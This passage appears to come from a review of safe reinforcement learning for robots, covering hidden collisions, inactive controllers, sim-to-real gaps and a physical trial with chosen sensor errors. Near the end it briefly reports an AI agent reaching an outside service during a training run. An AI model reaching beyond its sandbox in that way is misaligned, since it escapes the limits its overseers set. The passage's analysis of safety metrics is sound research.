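Reward can also rise as safety gets worse. On the drone's "Run" task, Fan and colleagues measured an average reward of 829 at the smallest error size and 964 at the largest, while the safety cost rose from 8.7 to 256. A tester would notice a problem because both rewards were below the 1,137 that the drone earned without errors, but a tester who compared only the two results with errors would prefer the more dangerous one.

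A learning curve can hide unsafe behaviour even without disturbances. In *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, Andersson and Doherty (2019) used PPO to train a simulated robot to stay near the centre of a small area while up to three obstacles moved around it. They deliberately kept the robot simple, with direct velocity control and no inertia. After five million steps, the reward curve looked as if learning had finished. After 40 million steps, the robot still had a hard collision, with more than 20% overlap, every five to ten minutes.

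The reward curve barely shows collisions this rare. An episode lasted 12.8 seconds, so there was roughly one hard collision every 23 to 47 episodes. If each collision reduced the reward by 200 points, the average would fall by only four to nine points per episode, on a graph that covered 5,000 points. Andersson and Doherty could see on a logarithmic scale that some runs were still improving slowly and others seemed stuck.

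This early result covered one algorithm on a toy problem, but the pattern has appeared again. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, several learners reached similar average rewards on a simulated cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor, but their worst results varied greatly, and in some situations policies failed the task completely.

### Controllers that are safe because they do very little

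A low fall count can reflect inactivity rather than safety. *SafeExplorer* includes flawed versions of its method in which learning collapsed, and most of the HalfCheetah runs with these versions ended with a negative reward. Some of these robots rarely fell because they barely moved.

A badly chosen safety setting can reduce falls but also reduce reward. When the four-legged Ant had to stay within a small, fixed safe region throughout training, it fell only four times on average but earned a reward of 990. With a region that grew during training, it fell 866 times and earned 2,698. Reporting only the falls would make the fixed region look over 200 times safer and leave out its lower reward.

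*SafeExplorer* also counts the falls that occur before a learner reaches a set reward and keeps it for a while. A run that never reaches that reward counts as unsolved, however few falls it has, so a learner can't rank well by staying inactive. However, the ranking depends on the chosen reward. On HalfCheetah, with a threshold of 2,400, all ten PPO-Lagrangian runs succeeded with typically one fall, while nine of ten *SafeExplorer* runs succeeded with typically eight. At thresholds of 2,850 and above, no other method both solved the task in more runs and had fewer falls than *SafeExplorer*. A designer who needs only modest performance would therefore choose a different method from one who needs a fast robot.

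### What the simulator leaves out

Results from simulated tasks describe only the simulated system. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robot manipulation, lists reasons why a safety claim can weaken on hardware, including differences in sensor noise, contact physics and motor limits, and variation between objects. A robot might still place objects accurately but press too hard, or a safeguard might trigger too late.

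Simulated noise is often independent from one step to the next, whereas real sensors can drift, lag or drop out. The hovering drone from the earlier sections coped well with independent errors but broke its limit when the same size of error was constant. A height sensor that lags by 0.2 seconds reads 20 cm too high when the drone sinks at 1 m/s, but has no error when the drone is still. If the sensor instead freezes when the drone is at 1.05 m and the target is 1.0 m, the controller keeps lowering the drone at about 5 cm per second, and the drone passes its limit of 0.9 m after a little over three seconds.

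Simulators only approximate contact and friction, and a learner may depend on the inaccuracies. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) illustrates this with a five-state example. The shortest path to the goal in the simulator passes through a state from which the real system can't recover. A learner that maximises simulated reward takes this path and fails completely in reality. More training in the same simulator would only make this failure more certain.

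The constraint in the code can also omit a real hazard. In Fan and colleagues' driving task, the cost counts only steps above 10 km/h. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode but add no cost, so a car that crashes without ever exceeding 10 km/h gets a perfect safety score. Huck and colleagues' count excludes collisions that don't indicate a fault in the robot. This is reasonable for finding design flaws, but those collisions can still hurt the worker.

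### Comparing simulated and real violations

Few studies report violation rates for the same policy in simulation and on hardware, and two from 2026 point in different directions.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies for a robot arm in matching simulated and physical scenes, with 30 runs for each of twelve combinations of policy and test condition. The policies had learned from examples rather than through safe exploration. Simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for success without a violation, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. The same kinds of accident still occurred in both settings. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer, both in the simulator and on the real arm.

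The low correlation may partly reflect the small number of runs. With 30 runs, a true violation rate of 20% usually gives a measured rate between 7% and 33%. If the twelve combinations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But the same interval for task success starts at about 0.7, so in this study the simulator clearly predicted whether the arm would succeed better than it predicted how often the arm would do something unsafe.

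*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) found that a wheeled Jackal robot was about as safe in reality as in simulation. The robot, trained to be especially cautious about rare bad outcomes, had a safety rate of 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% over 500 real trials. Its success rate was 98.3% in simulation and 90.0% in reality. If the safety rate is the percentage of trials that were safe, about four of the 500 real trials were unsafe, and the true rate of unsafe trials is probably between 0.2% and 2%.

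This result comes from one cautious policy in a laboratory whose layout matched the simulation. The task may also have helped, because a navigating robot can allow for simulator errors by keeping extra distance from every obstacle, whereas a robot arm has to touch objects. Two studies aren't enough to confirm that explanation.

Some researchers test on a second simulator instead of the real system, which lets them control how test conditions differ from training. In *SPiDR* (2025), policies from ordinary training broke their constraints on every task when the test simulator differed from the training one. Domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical parameters during training, did not prevent this. SPiDR adds a pessimistic penalty to account for the difference, and was the only method to meet the constraint on a race-car task. The paper also reports a safe transfer to a real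 Unitree Go1 robot.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) found that SPiDR also stayed safe in the paper's tests, but only with a penalty tuned separately for each target environment. A designer may not know how large the penalty should be before trying the policy on a real machine.

That paper instead tests each new policy statistically before adopting it, and analyses how much data this takes. No amount of data can certify an unsafe policy, and a safe one may need more data if the simulator is less accurate or the policy is closer to its cost limit. Suppose a drone's policy has a cost limit of 2 and an average simulated cost of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 4 between episodes. If the simulator is exact, the real average cost is 1.5 below the limit, and about 20 real episodes would typically be enough to confirm with 95% confidence that the policy is within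 it. If the real average cost is 1 higher than simulated, it is only 0.5 below the limit, and confirming this would typically take about 170 episodes.

### A trial on a physical robot

Fan and colleagues also tested their sensor errors on a real robot, a small ROSMASTER R2 driving around an indoor track. Its policy had learned on the robot itself, using PPO-Lagrangian. The robot's software compressed each camera image into 128 numbers and added the measured speed and rate of turn. The researchers then changed each of these inputs by at most 0.1 before the policy received them. As in their simulated tests, they chose the errors without access to the policy's network.

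Each test segment lasted up to 300 steps. The cost was the share of the 300 steps in which the robot exceeded a speed or turning limit or had already left the track. Leaving the track early therefore raised the cost.

| Errors added | Segments that left the track | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random, up to 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Chosen, up to 0.1 | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |

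The difference between chosen and random errors is very unlikely to be due to chance. If both kinds of error were equally harmful and the segments were independent, the chance of all 17 exits occurring in the 19 segments with chosen errors would be about one in 2,000. The testers didn't alternate between the conditions, so a change in the robot or the room could have affected the comparison. But each session ended with an undisturbed run, and none of those left the track, so the exits were not caused by the robot breaking down.

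The trial is much less informative about random noise than about chosen errors. With random noise there were no exits in five segments, which is compatible with a true exit rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. Further tests with errors twice as large produced no exits in nine segments, which still allows a rate of up to 28%. With chosen errors there were 17 exits in 19 segments, which implies a true rate of at least 70% at the same confidence level.

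In this trial, deliberately chosen errors were far more dangerous than random errors of the same maximum size, at least on this robot and track. This confirms on hardware that a random-noise test can miss a serious weakness. The trial doesn't show how often a real camera would cause such a failure, because the testers changed the inputs in software rather than interfering with the camera. It also doesn't test whether safety in simulation carries over to hardware, since the policy had trained on the real robot.

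### Why researchers count violations that harm nobody

A simulated fall does no physical damage as long as the learner's actions stay inside the simulated environment. That isn't guaranteed for every kind of learner. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an AI agent had reached an outside service during a training run.

Researchers count simulated violations mainly to estimate what the same learner would do if it trained on a real machine. According to *SafeExplorer*, the number of falls limits real-world training more than the final reward does. In tests on a simulated Go1, PPO fell 17,458 times during training and *SafeExplorer* fell 830 times. If the robot took 50 steps a second, the 16 million training steps would take 89 hours. PPO would fall about every 18 seconds and *SafeExplorer* about every six and a half minutes. Few owners would accept even the lower rate on a real robot, and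 the paper doesn't claim that its method makes training on hardware practical.

If the designer plans to train entirely in simulation, only the safety of the finished policy matters, so the number of times the controller enters unsafe states during training is a poor measure of safety.

Violation counts from simulated training can also be misleading when the designer does plan to train on hardware, because that training would rarely start from scratch. A robot that first learns to walk in a simulator avoids most of the falls an untrained one would have, so comparing untrained learners may not predict which is safer during the remaining training. A more relevant test would start both learners from the same pretrained policy, change the simulator to represent the real machine, and count violations after that change.

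A fall count, like a fixed penalty per fall, doesn't distinguish mild falls from severe ones. If the damage depends on the impact, the tester should also record the speed or force of each fall. But simulated forces depend on how the simulator approximates contact, so the tester should check them against a few controlled drops of the real robot.
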